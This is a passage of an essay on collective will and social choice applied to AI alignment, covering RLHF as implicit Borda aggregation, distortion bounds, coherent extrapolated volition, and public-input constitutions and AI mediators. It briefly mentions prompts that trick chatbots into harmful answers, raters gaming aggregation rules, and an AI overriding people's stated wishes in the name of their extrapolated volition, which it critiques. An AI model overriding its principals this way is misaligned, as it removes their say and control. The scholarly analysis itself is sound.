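The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in "Against Deliberation" (1997) that an equal right to speak does not give people equal influence. Some people are better at the calm, general arguments that deliberation rewards, and listeners take some speakers more seriously whatever they say. Sanders pointed to studies of American juries, in which men and people of higher status tended to talk more. She suggested giving more room to testimony, in which people describe their own experience without having to present it as an argument about the common good.

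Deliberative theorists can accept much of this. List's definition of deliberation, for example, includes telling stories and sharing experiences. Trained moderators can also restrain those who talk too much, which may be why Luskin and colleagues found so little domination. But their measure tracks changes of opinion on the survey questions, so it cannot detect a concern that nobody felt able to raise.

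Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, objects to consensus as an aim. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that conflict between values is permanent, and that every consensus is a temporary product of power that leaves somebody out. She wants democracy to turn enemies into adversaries, who keep fighting but accept each other's right to do so. John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer (2006) reply that even critics of consensus need some test for what people may contribute to political debate, which makes agreement possible at a higher level. Mouffe herself expects adversaries to accept liberty and equality. The reply is fair, but people who agree on what may be said can still disagree about what to do. Mouffe's warning applies especially to meetings that end when the chairman announces that everyone agrees. Those who have merely given up arguing then seem to have consented, whereas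 a vote would have recorded their dissent.

### Why people still vote

Some deliberative theorists once hoped that discussion might make voting unnecessary. As the political theorist Jon Elster summarised the idea, rational discussion would tend to make preferences unanimous, so there would be no need to combine them. List notes that very few organisations decide by pure consensus (the Quakers are the usual example), and he thinks it more realistic for people to talk first and then vote. Cohen accepted that even ideal deliberation may have to end in a majority vote. Habermas regarded such a vote as a pause in a discussion that the minority may reopen.

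Mackie complains that deliberative theory has treated voting as an afterthought. He also doubts that debating a proposal changes many minds before the vote, because a person's opinions support one another and arguments tend to work slowly and indirectly. Deliberative polls show that opinions can change in a weekend, but participants spend that weekend with briefing papers and experts, and few citizens prepare for an election that way.

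Discussion can sometimes repair a vote that would otherwise go wrong. List describes a model by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer in which twelve jurors must be unanimous to convict. Each has one private piece of evidence, which is right 70 per cent of the time, and each wants to convict only if the probability of guilt exceeds 99 per cent. If they all vote according to their own evidence, the probability that they convict an innocent person is 0.3¹², less than one in a million.

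But a juror whose evidence suggests innocence may reason that her vote matters only if the other eleven vote guilty. If they are voting on their evidence, eleven pieces then point to guilt and only hers to innocence. If guilt and innocence were equally likely at the start, the odds of guilt are (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or almost 4,800 to 1, so she should vote guilty too. If every juror reasons like this, they will convict whatever their evidence. If they talk first, they can share all twelve pieces and agree to convict when at least nine point to guilt. They have no motive to lie, since they all want the same standard of proof, though jurors who wanted different standards might.

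Discussion before a vote does not always make the results consistent. The three workers in List and Pettit's example had talked before they cast the votes that led to their dilemma. Further discussion might bring their views closer, but List and Pettit doubt that the workers could count on this, and cite Sunstein's work on polarisation as a reason.

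## AI systems that serve an aggregate of preferences

Developers of a chatbot with millions of users usually ask some people, separately, which of two answers is better, because they cannot gather all the users for a discussion. They then train the chatbot on the results, so its behaviour depends on an aggregate of the preferences they collected, although the method was originally designed for a single user.

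### How training adds up the raters

The method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps. A language model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to fit a *reward model*, a program that gives any answer a score. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly, while limiting how much its way of writing changes.

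The scores have to predict what raters will choose. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, says that a rater prefers answer *x* to answer *y* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*x*)))

where *r*(*x*) is the score of *x*. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If *x* scores one point more, it is 73 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

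If 60 per cent of choices favour one answer over another, the formula puts the two answers' scores about 0.4 apart. The gap is the same whether every rater picks the first answer six times out of ten, or 60 of 100 raters always pick it and the other 40 never do. The formula thus treats disagreement between people as if it were one person's hesitation. According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), the reward model is "performing an act of aggregation" when raters disagree.

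### A hidden Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model trained on data with *hidden context* aggregates raters' preferences by Borda count. That is, it ranks answers by the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to each of the others. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, since developers pool the choices anonymously.

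Suppose a chatbot can give answers A, B or C, where C is a clumsier version of B. Sixty per cent of raters rank A over B over C, and 40 per cent rank B over C over A. If the raters compare each pair equally often, and we set A's score to zero, these are the results:

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
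| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The reward model gives B the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B. It predicts that 58 per cent of raters will choose B over A, but only 40 per cent do.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the scores always rank answers by their actual win rates. The formula predicts a higher average win rate against rivals for an answer with a higher score. When the scores fit best, each answer's predicted average equals its actual average, so an answer with a higher score must also have a higher actual win rate.

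If the raters had compared only A and B, A would have won by 60 to 40. B wins because the data also include C, which every rater ranks below B. Sensitivity to near-copies is a familiar weakness of the Borda count, and it matters more for language models than for elections because a model can paraphrase the same answer any number of times. Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60 per cent who prefer A pretended to prefer C to B, A would come first.

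A small change in how developers prepare the data can have the same effect. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers keep only the majority's verdict on each pair of answers and discard the rest as noise. Training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats by a majority. A beats both its rivals, so it would win. Discarding the minority verdicts therefore affects which raters get the answer they prefer.

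These results assume unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score. A real reward model also has to estimate scores for answers that weren't in its training data and the preferences of people who weren't asked.

### When a minority cares more

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Its developers ask customers whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose that 80 per cent of the customers have high incomes and find the information slightly annoying, so each loses 1 unit of welfare, while each low-income student gains 20 units. Mentioning the grant would raise average welfare by 3.2 units. But 80 per cent of the raters prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

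If the low-income students gained only 2 units each, mentioning the grant would lower average welfare by 0.4 units, but the raters would make the same choices. No method can distinguish these two cases from such comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They also found that reward models do rank answers by average welfare under certain conditions, roughly when the differences between raters are random and follow the same pattern for every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet these conditions because the grant matters far more to one group than the other. The researchers add that giving more weight to extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

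Developers can at least detect that raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer, whereas an ordinary reward model gives a single score that averages over disagreement. They trained the models on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about which answer was more helpful and half about which was less harmful, without labels to show which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25 per cent of the time. One of the new models did so only 13 per cent of the time when each answer was judged by a score near the bottom of its range, and it was almost as good at recognising helpful answers.

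### How far the result can fall short

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how much users can lose on average. They describe the reward model as representing a "mythical" user, whose tastes best explain everyone's choices but who may not resemble anyone. In their theory, each real user assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1. Between two answers, she tends to choose the one she values more, and a number β measures how reliably she does so. The *distortion* of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value that any permitted chatbot could give users to the average value that the method achieves. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

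A numerical version of one of their proofs shows where the loss comes from. One fifth of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. A's average value is therefore 0.2, and every other answer's is 0.08. If β is 5, the first group chooses A over another answer 99 per cent of the time, and the second group does so 38 per cent of the time. Overall, A wins almost exactly half its comparisons, and so does every other answer. The results don't distinguish A from the other answers, so if there are many of them, the method will probably pick one that gives users less than half the average value of A.

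Gölz and colleagues proved that when each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below β/2. Better calculation cannot remove this loss, because it comes from asking people only which answer they prefer. The Borda count does worse, with a distortion of at least about β when β is large.

The requirement that the chatbot stay close to its earlier behaviour can make the distortion of RLHF much worse. Suppose raters mostly compared A and B with a third answer, C, which the chatbot hardly ever gives. The scores of A and B then mainly reflect how often each beat C. A few users who love B can lift its score above A's, even though A is better for users on average. Training will then move the chatbot from A to B. In such cases, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. The example requires raters to compare answers very different from those the chatbot tends to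 write, and Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the compared answers match the ones it tends to write.

A method called *Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. It does this without scores. If the raters were the three voters whose preferences form a cycle, it would give each of their three options a third of the time. Its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum of about β/2, even when the chatbot has to stay close to its earlier behaviour.

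All these figures are worst cases, so they don't measure how much the users of any actual chatbot lose. They also depend on the assumption that a value of 1 means the same for every user. Arrow rejected this kind of comparison between people.

### Choosing the rule deliberately

Training an AI system on many people's preferences aggregates them anyway, so developers might as well choose the aggregation rule deliberately. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) propose using social choice theory to choose it in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They think this would make AI systems fairer, more accurate on questions of fact, and more widely accepted.

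Developers first have to decide whom to ask. Ideally, they would ask everyone the system affects, but they have often recruited raters through online platforms such as Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Conitzer and colleagues suggest drawing a representative sample, as organisers do for citizens' assemblies, or letting people elect or appoint others to give feedback for them. Developers also have to choose a form of feedback that is easy to give, reveals something about people's values, and can be used in training. Written comments meet the first two requirements but could not be used in training, at least with the methods of 2024.

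The rule for combining the feedback can select more than one answer. A chatbot that always gives the same answer to a controversial question will leave out some side of the debate. It could instead vary its answers, or list several that together represent what people think. This makes the problem easier than Riker's, because a legislature has to pass a single budget.

Researchers have since tested particular rules against the conditions that social choice theorists use. One condition is that a reward model should not rank an answer below another that everyone likes less. Luise Ge and colleagues found in 2024 that reward models which score answers by a weighted sum of their features can violate conditions like this. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) reports guarantees obtained by adapting a rule from social choice, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards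 in Alignment* examines what must be given up for such guarantees. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues formulated the condition that adding a near-copy of an answer should hardly change the scores of unrelated answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) extends the study of distortion to groups of users, who can fare badly even when users do well on average.

*Axiomatic Choice* (2025) questions whether social choice is a broad enough framework. People who can only rank a fixed list of options may be unable to express what they think is right or wrong about those options, but if they can write whatever they like, somebody has to interpret what they write.

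### Coherent extrapolated volition

Raters report what they prefer now. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had proposed a much more ambitious aggregate for an AI far more intelligent than people. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for A but his *volition* is for B. The AI would apply the same idea to humanity by working out what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more like the people we wish we were, and it would act where those wishes agreed.

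Yudkowsky's definition also requires us to have "grown up farther together". People influence one another, sometimes for the better, so the AI would have to predict their conversations as well, rather than what each person would come to want if she made all her decisions alone. Coherent extrapolated volition is therefore closer to a forecast of how a very long discussion would end than to a sum of separately corrected wishes.

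Yudkowsky's proposed AI would weigh how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak and confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about, and a wish would count for less if people today could not understand it. The programmers would have no more say than anyone else, and if people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop safely. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point. The AI would use it to find out what humanity wanted in its place, which might be quite different.

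The proposal resembles Bosanquet's real will, and Yudkowsky saw the danger of overriding people in the name of what they would want. Between human beings, he wrote, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition against Fred's protests. He thought different precautions applied to a machine, which might be able to examine Fred's brain. Better predictions would not answer Hobhouse's objection that what John Jones would want after changing is not what he wills now, though they would help.

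The requirement of growing up together has a similar problem. In a June 2004 mailing list message, Yudkowsky insisted that the collective volition was itself doing something and was not merely data for the AI. But the people whose wishes it combines have talked to one another only in the AI's predictions. Suppose the AI correctly predicts that the ten friends would choose Banff after a long discussion, but they never have it. If one of them drives somewhere else, the others have no grounds for complaint, because they haven't decided anything.

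The designers also have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, counts coherent extrapolated volition among the proposals for making AI follow the aggregate views of society, and points out that designers must define "society" in advance and cannot "let the AI figure it out". Yudkowsky accepted that the programmers choose the starting point, though he hoped that a good enough start would correct itself. But his AI starts from the wishes of people now alive, so only they would have a say in whether future generations should count.

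### Preferences as the wrong target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to treating preferences as basic. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, often differently in different situations, and some of their values cannot be measured on a common scale. A single score may therefore misrepresent even one person. Aggregation adds another confusion, because developers often ask raters to judge answers by one standard and then treat the replies as what the raters want all things considered. For example, a rater may judge one answer less harmful than another and still prefer to receive the other.

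Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. For example, a user might enjoy flattery and still agree that a good assistant should not flatter. Different systems could follow different standards, so nobody would need to find one ranking of preferences for all of humanity.

This proposal fits a theory of group will better than RLHF does, because people settle a question when they agree on a standard, but not when they merely report their preferences. It still needs aggregation, because negotiators may fail to agree, as the members of the philosophy department did about what kind of philosopher they needed, and will then need a rule for deciding.

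### Two kinds of aggregation

A chatbot that answers a frightened patient may have to weigh honesty against kindness. Weighing such considerations is moral aggregation, while combining the opinions of different people is social aggregation. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that social aggregation cannot replace moral aggregation and "merely relocates it". If developers ask a hundred raters which answer to the patient is better, each rater has to weigh honesty against kindness herself, and nobody else sees how she did it. The developers also make moral judgments when they decide whom to ask and whether strong feelings should count for more.

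The discursive dilemma makes the problem more serious. Developers could ask raters to judge an answer as a whole, or they could ask separately whether it is honest enough and kind enough and then combine the majority views. The two methods can produce opposite results, as in the example of the three-judge court, and developers cannot decide which to use by counting opinions.

### Whether there is a group to serve

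In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg criticises every proposal for a powerful AI that does what a group wants. He starts with an AI that adopts any option that beats all others in a head-to-head vote. If 51 per cent of people agreed about everything and mildly wanted the AI to hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible, it would do so. In ordinary politics, the risk of civil war would deter such a majority, but a sufficiently powerful AI would remove that risk.

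Adding up utilities can also be unsafe, even though the victims care much more than the majority, because the result depends on how everyone's utilities are put on a common scale. One method gives each person's utilities the same variance, or spread. Cederborg imagines Bob, who wants only one outcome and considers all the others equally worthless. If there are a million possible outcomes, this method makes Bob's favourite worth about 1,000 units more to him than any other. For someone who likes half of the outcomes and dislikes the other half equally, the difference between a good outcome and a bad one is only 2 units. Bob could therefore outweigh nearly 500 such people, and with enough possible outcomes he could outweigh everyone on Earth.

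In a later version of coherent extrapolated volition, a representative of each person bargains with the others, and a lottery settles the vote if they do not agree. This protects minorities from a narrow majority. But it also rewards anyone who threatens to vote for universal suffering, since the others will make concessions to avoid even a small chance of it, and people who want to do more harm can demand larger concessions.

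Cederborg's first conclusion from these cases is that humanity has no will for the AI to get right or wrong until somebody chooses a rule. Fred can object if an AI misinterprets him, but nobody can object on humanity's behalf, because people disagree even about how to resolve their disagreements. This argument is close to Riker's and has the same weakness, since the choice of rule matters only where reasonable rules give different results.

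The second conclusion does not depend on that. Suppose Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it, while everyone else wants the AI to change him so that he stops liking it. They disagree about nothing else, and nobody cares about autonomy as a principle. Any AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, but an AI that gave each person real influence over what it wants for that person would leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that no AI can do both, and that we should want the second kind. He compares people to the cells of a man who wants to upload his mind to a computer. Uploading may be good for the man but kill his cells, just as what a group wants may be bad for its members.

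The example shows that serving a group's will, even a clear one, does not guarantee its members' safety. But it rules out by assumption the usual remedy, an agreement that some matters are not the group's business. Rousseau confined the general will to laws that apply to everyone alike, and an AI could have similar limits. Cederborg might say that such an AI no longer simply does what the group wants, which seems right and is a reason to want the limits.

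### The case for counting

Defenders of aggregation can answer that any system which serves many people must handle their disagreements somehow. Developers who do not choose a rule still end up with one, like those who used a Borda count without knowing it. Halpern and colleagues argue that social choice theory exposes the moral assumptions in such rules so that people can compare them. An explicit rule is also easier to criticise. The method of adding up utilities was exact enough for Cederborg to work out that Bob would win, but nobody can do a similar calculation for the instruction to be a good assistant. A rule can also count everyone equally, whereas a developer who relies on his own idea of what people need may forget the low-income students.

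This is a good argument for replacing hidden rules with explicit ones, but it applies only if developers publish the rule and choose the raters fairly, since the rule counts only the people they ask. An explicit rule may also show manipulators what to target. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) warns that someone could try to change society's values to change the AI.

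Even a fair and public count of the raters' choices would not by itself give them a common will. A rater does not need to know what the other raters chose or how the developers will combine the choices. Like the seventeen philosophers who gave the dean their rankings, the raters leave the decision to somebody else.

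## AI systems that serve a will formed together

Since 2023, several projects have asked people for more than a choice between two answers. They differ in whether participants discuss the questions together, commit themselves to anything, or only have their answers counted in a better way.

### A constitution from a thousand people

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a training method called *Constitutional AI*. The developers write a list of principles, called the constitution, and a model uses them to choose between pairs of answers. These choices become training data. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, let members of the public supply the principles.

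For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements. After 30 votes, they could add statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275.

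Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. This favoured statements with support in both groups over those with the most support overall. If two thirds of the participants are in the first group, a statement that 90 per cent of that group and 40 per cent of the second accept has 73 per cent support overall but scores only 0.36. A statement that 70 per cent of each group accepts scores 0.49, so it ranks higher despite having less overall support. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution, and reworded them as instructions.

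*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule, since principles chosen by most participants would govern everyone. That is true, but the majority had to be large. The lowest successful score was about 0.72, so every principle had the support of at least 72 per cent of each group. The method does not protect minorities too small or scattered for the software to treat as a group. Participants did support a principle about accessibility for people with disabilities, but the method could not have protected disabled people if the others had been indifferent.

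The public constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's but put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions they tested and did equally well in language and mathematics. However, they had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) also points out.

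The participants did more than raters do. They knew they were helping to write rules for a chatbot. They could vote on one another's proposals, but they could not ask for reasons or suggest amendments. On average they voted on fewer than forty statements each, and nobody voted on the finished constitution.

High support for each principle doesn't mean that anyone supports them all. If a different 15 per cent of people reject each of seven principles, everybody may reject at least one. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, so the participants chose what the chatbot should take into account, but not what it should do when those considerations conflict. The process is a better way of counting individual opinions, with an agenda that the participants helped to write.

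### OpenAI's consultation

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries with the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. They did not read the Model Spec. A language model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

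Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company acknowledges that it did not ask the participants whether the proposals reflected their views. It also focused on preferences the participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. Even the 80 per cent figure depends on how the language model interpreted a document that is vague in places.

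The participants explained their rankings to OpenAI, which gave the company more information than rankings alone, but they did not explain them to one another. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in such methods "to help keep humanity in control" of AI. Consultation can inform the people in control, but these participants could not decide anything, because the reviewers were free to reject every proposal.

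### A machine that drafts common ground

Researchers at Google DeepMind came closer to discussion with an AI mediator that they named the Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British adults, usually in groups of five, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure had these steps:

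1. Each member privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them.
3. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select the best drafts.
4. The members ranked these drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
5. The machine used the criticisms to write new statements, which the members ranked again.

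The third step is a simulated election, with a voting rule that near-copies of a statement cannot distort. This avoids the weakness of the Borda count, which ordinary training implicitly uses.

In one experiment with 75 groups, members compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator and preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were somewhat longer, but members endorsed them more strongly even when the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators were randomly chosen participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result does not show that the machine is better than a professional mediator.

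Members also preferred the revised statements to the first ones, by 64 to 68 per cent in three sets of groups. To test whether members simply favoured whatever came later, the researchers had another 50 groups rank two kinds of revision. The groups ranked revisions that took account of their criticisms above revisions that ignored them. Opinions within groups moved closer together after mediation, but not when people exchanged views directly.

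These results support Manin's view that people form opinions by hearing reasons. But the members never addressed one another; each dealt privately with the machine, as parties to a dispute do when a mediator goes from room to room. A member could criticise the group's statement but could not ask the person behind a claim to defend it, though Habermas's rules require that this be possible. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. That side matters especially when people plan to act together, because they need to know who will stand by what the group has said.

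The members did not commit themselves to anything either, since someone may rank a statement first merely because the others are worse. The procedure would need only a small addition to create a joint commitment of the kind Gilbert describes. All the members would have to openly accept the winning statement as theirs until they changed it together. It would not matter that a machine had written the words, just as it does not matter that a lawyer drafted a contract.

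In a follow-up essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025) ask whether such a machine could serve very large groups. Fishkin has argued that mass participation, equality and real deliberation are hard to achieve together. A machine that reads every opinion might help, but only if it predicts everyone's rankings equally well. Language models may do worse with people who write non-standard English. Members of a small group can correct a bad prediction when they rank the statements themselves, but a million people could rank only the few drafts that the predictions had already selected. The essay also reports that the machine gave minorities more than proportional weight after the criticisms.

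### Recording what people value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, think that preferences and written principles are a poor basis for such projects. A preference does not show whether someone acted from conviction, social pressure or addiction. A principle such as "The AI should be fun", from Collective Constitutional AI, gives little guidance. Even "be helpful" is unclear when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam.

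They also argue that aligning an AI system with the organisation that runs it is not enough, because the organisation's goals may be harmful. For example, people join a social network for meaningful connections, but the platform measures this as daily active users, and investors measure it as revenue. "Full-stack" alignment would simultaneously align AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value.

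For this purpose, Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which record what a value is about and how it relates to other values, without saying which values people should hold. Their main example is a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, in which a chatbot interviewed people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some people who at first wanted ChatGPT to tell her "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" found on reflection that they cared about whether she could talk to trusted people with more experience.

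The participants then judged whether moving from one such value to another would make someone wiser. A *moral graph* combines these judgments to show which values people consider wisest in a given situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

The interviews can uncover agreement that slogans hide, and asking participants about wisdom resembles Rousseau's demand that citizens judge what is good for everyone. But each participant reflects with a chatbot and then judges other people's values alone, so the process provides better premises for a decision but doesn't have participants make one together.

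Edelman and colleagues go further and suggest that AI representatives could use such graphs to act for citizens when events move too fast for a vote. For example, a representative might negotiate with a company whose AI systems were planning a large construction project. It would have to extrapolate from people's values to cases they had never considered, as coherent extrapolated volition would do for all of humanity. Citizens could make the representative's decisions their own in a stronger sense if they had agreed in advance to be bound by them and could dismiss the representative. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal is still mostly theoretical.

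### Trained to agree

AI representatives would also have to negotiate with one another. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to do this by having it talk to a copy of itself. They used 1,100 artificial dilemmas, such as which of two patients should get a hospital's last ventilator, and 25 pairs of opposed personalities, such as one that minimises costs and one that maximises quality. The copies had up to seven turns each to agree on a plan. A separate model judged whether they had agreed and scored the result, giving zero if they had not.

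Other language models judged the model considerably better at resolving conflicts after training. The researchers trained it for what they call "Collective Agency", meaning the growth of knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. This goal does not concern whether any group has made a decision, and no human parties took part.

Someone who negotiates for others must sometimes walk away, but here walking away always scored zero. A model trained this way may learn to accept agreements that the people it represents would have refused. Mouffe's warning about consensus applies, since a party that gives up its objection looks the same as one that has changed its mind. Scoring a failed negotiation by what each side would have without a deal would give the model an incentive to refuse bad deals.

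### Measuring who has influence

A company can hold a consultation and then ignore it, so it would be useful to measure how far a finished system responds to what people want. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose treating the system as a voting rule, with people's preferences as its input and its behaviour as its output. Researchers could then test it against the conditions they use for elections. Weak Pareto, for example, would require that if everyone affected prefers one behaviour to another, the system does not adopt the less preferred one.

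Bachmann and colleagues also list the decisions in a system's development on which people could have a say. The first is whether to build it for a given purpose at all, and later ones concern the training data, labels, model design and training goals. The public influenced only a small part of this process in the earlier projects. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI supplied principles for a model but did not choose the rest of its training.

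Bachmann and colleagues do not recommend particular procedures, and they did not test the framework on people. It could reveal when a consultation changed nothing. But a good result would show that people had influence, not that they had a common will, because a system could respond perfectly to the preferences of a million people who had never decided anything together.

### What the workers want

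Suppose the three workers from the discursive dilemma put an AI system in charge of their company's money and tell it to do what they want about the guard against electrocution. If the system counts their conclusions, which are all against the pay sacrifice, it keeps the wages as they are. If it follows their premises, it buys the guard. More information about their opinions would not help it choose, since it already has all of them.

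It would help if the workers decided how to decide. If they have agreed to vote on the premises, the system should buy the guard, and if they have agreed to vote on the conclusion, it should leave their wages alone. If they have agreed on neither, it should send the question back to them, because if it picked a method, it would be doing what the chairman did when he chose which questions to put to the vote.

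Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that a system should stop giving ordinary answers when its objectives conflict, when people with a legitimate stake disagree, or when it lacks information it needs. It should then ask for clarification, set out the different positions, or pass the matter to people who are accountable for it. They tested four models on 91 artificial prompts, and only 13.7 per cent of the responses handled the difficulty properly. They present this as a demonstration of the problem, not an estimate of how common it is.

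The workers' case would be hard for such a system to recognise. If it asks only whether they want to give up the rise, they all say no, and it detects no disagreement. The conflict appears only when it asks for their reasons. Their unanimity would settle the matter if the company never had to decide anything else. But suppose an insurer asks next week whether the company considers the danger serious. The majority view is that it does, so the company will have to explain why it rejected a guard that it also considers effective and affordable.

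The system's wording also matters, because workers may answer differently if asked "Do you want to lose your pay rise?" rather than "Do you want to prevent a serious danger?" The system should show them both results and ask which of their judgments they want to give up. It can set the money aside while they decide, which keeps both options open. But the workers will still be exposed to the danger, so they should also say in advance what the system should do in the meantime. The system should return only the questions that their procedures don't settle, since they would have no reason to use it if it returned every question.

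### Companies, states, users and humanity

The same questions arise for larger *principals*, the people or groups an AI system acts for. The table shows how well four larger principals satisfy the accounts of collective will.

| | Sum of preferences | Shared plans | Joint commitment | Group agent | Will formed by discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company | Yes | Among those who run it | Among those who openly accepted its procedures | Yes | Sometimes |
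| A democratic state | Yes | Among officials and active citizens | Doubtful for most citizens | Yes | Partly |
| A chatbot's users | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Humanity | In principle | No | No | No | No |

A "yes" in the first column means only that somebody could choose a rule and do the counting. The fourth column matters most in practice, because a group agent has procedures that settle what it intends. An AI system working for a company can find out what the board has decided, but it should not infer that the employees want the same thing. Many of them may care as little about the company's plans as the physics student did about the space race.

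A state also has procedures for making decisions, but so does a dictatorship, so an AI system that carries out a state's decisions may be serving very few of its people. In a democracy, the system has better grounds for treating the law as the citizens' decision. Officials make Bosanquet's mistake if they tell the system to ignore the law, claiming to know what the people really want.

The users of a chatbot have even less in common than the picnickers in Searle's park, who could see one another. When a developer says "our users decided," it usually means that it asked some of them and then made the decision itself. But users could form an association and elect a council, and the developer could agree to follow the council's decisions on certain matters. There would then be a group agent for the chatbot to serve, though it would include only the users who had joined.

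Humanity has no council through which it can form a will together. States can sign a treaty about AI, but that is a decision by many group agents, and it represents people only as well as their governments do. An AI system told to do what humanity wants must therefore choose a rule for counting people's preferences, predict what humanity would want, or follow its developer's opinion.

### Those left out

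Even a group with a clear will can leave out people its decisions affect. Suppose an apprentice works beside the dangerous machine but has no vote in the company. The three workers could discuss the guard carefully, commit to a decision and carry it out consistently, and the apprentice would still have had no part in it.

Bao and colleagues count people as legitimate stakeholders if a decision materially affects their welfare, rights or responsibilities, which would include the apprentice. Bachmann and colleagues include everyone affected. They suggest that campaign groups, civil society organisations or regulators could speak for people who lack the technical knowledge to take part. They also want a democratic body, perhaps a deliberative council advised by experts, to decide how much weight each group should have.

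Unlike an apprentice, people who are not yet born cannot choose a representative or complain if she does the job badly. Whoever speaks for them can describe their interests but cannot report what they have decided. The same is true of an AI system that predicts their wishes. So protecting them cannot depend on finding out their will.

### Fair principles instead of a collective will

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) proposes a different aim. People hold different but reasonable moral views, and an AI system built on one of them would impose it on everyone else. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, therefore looks for principles that people can accept as fair even if they want different things and have different reasons for accepting them. He considers three ways of finding such principles.

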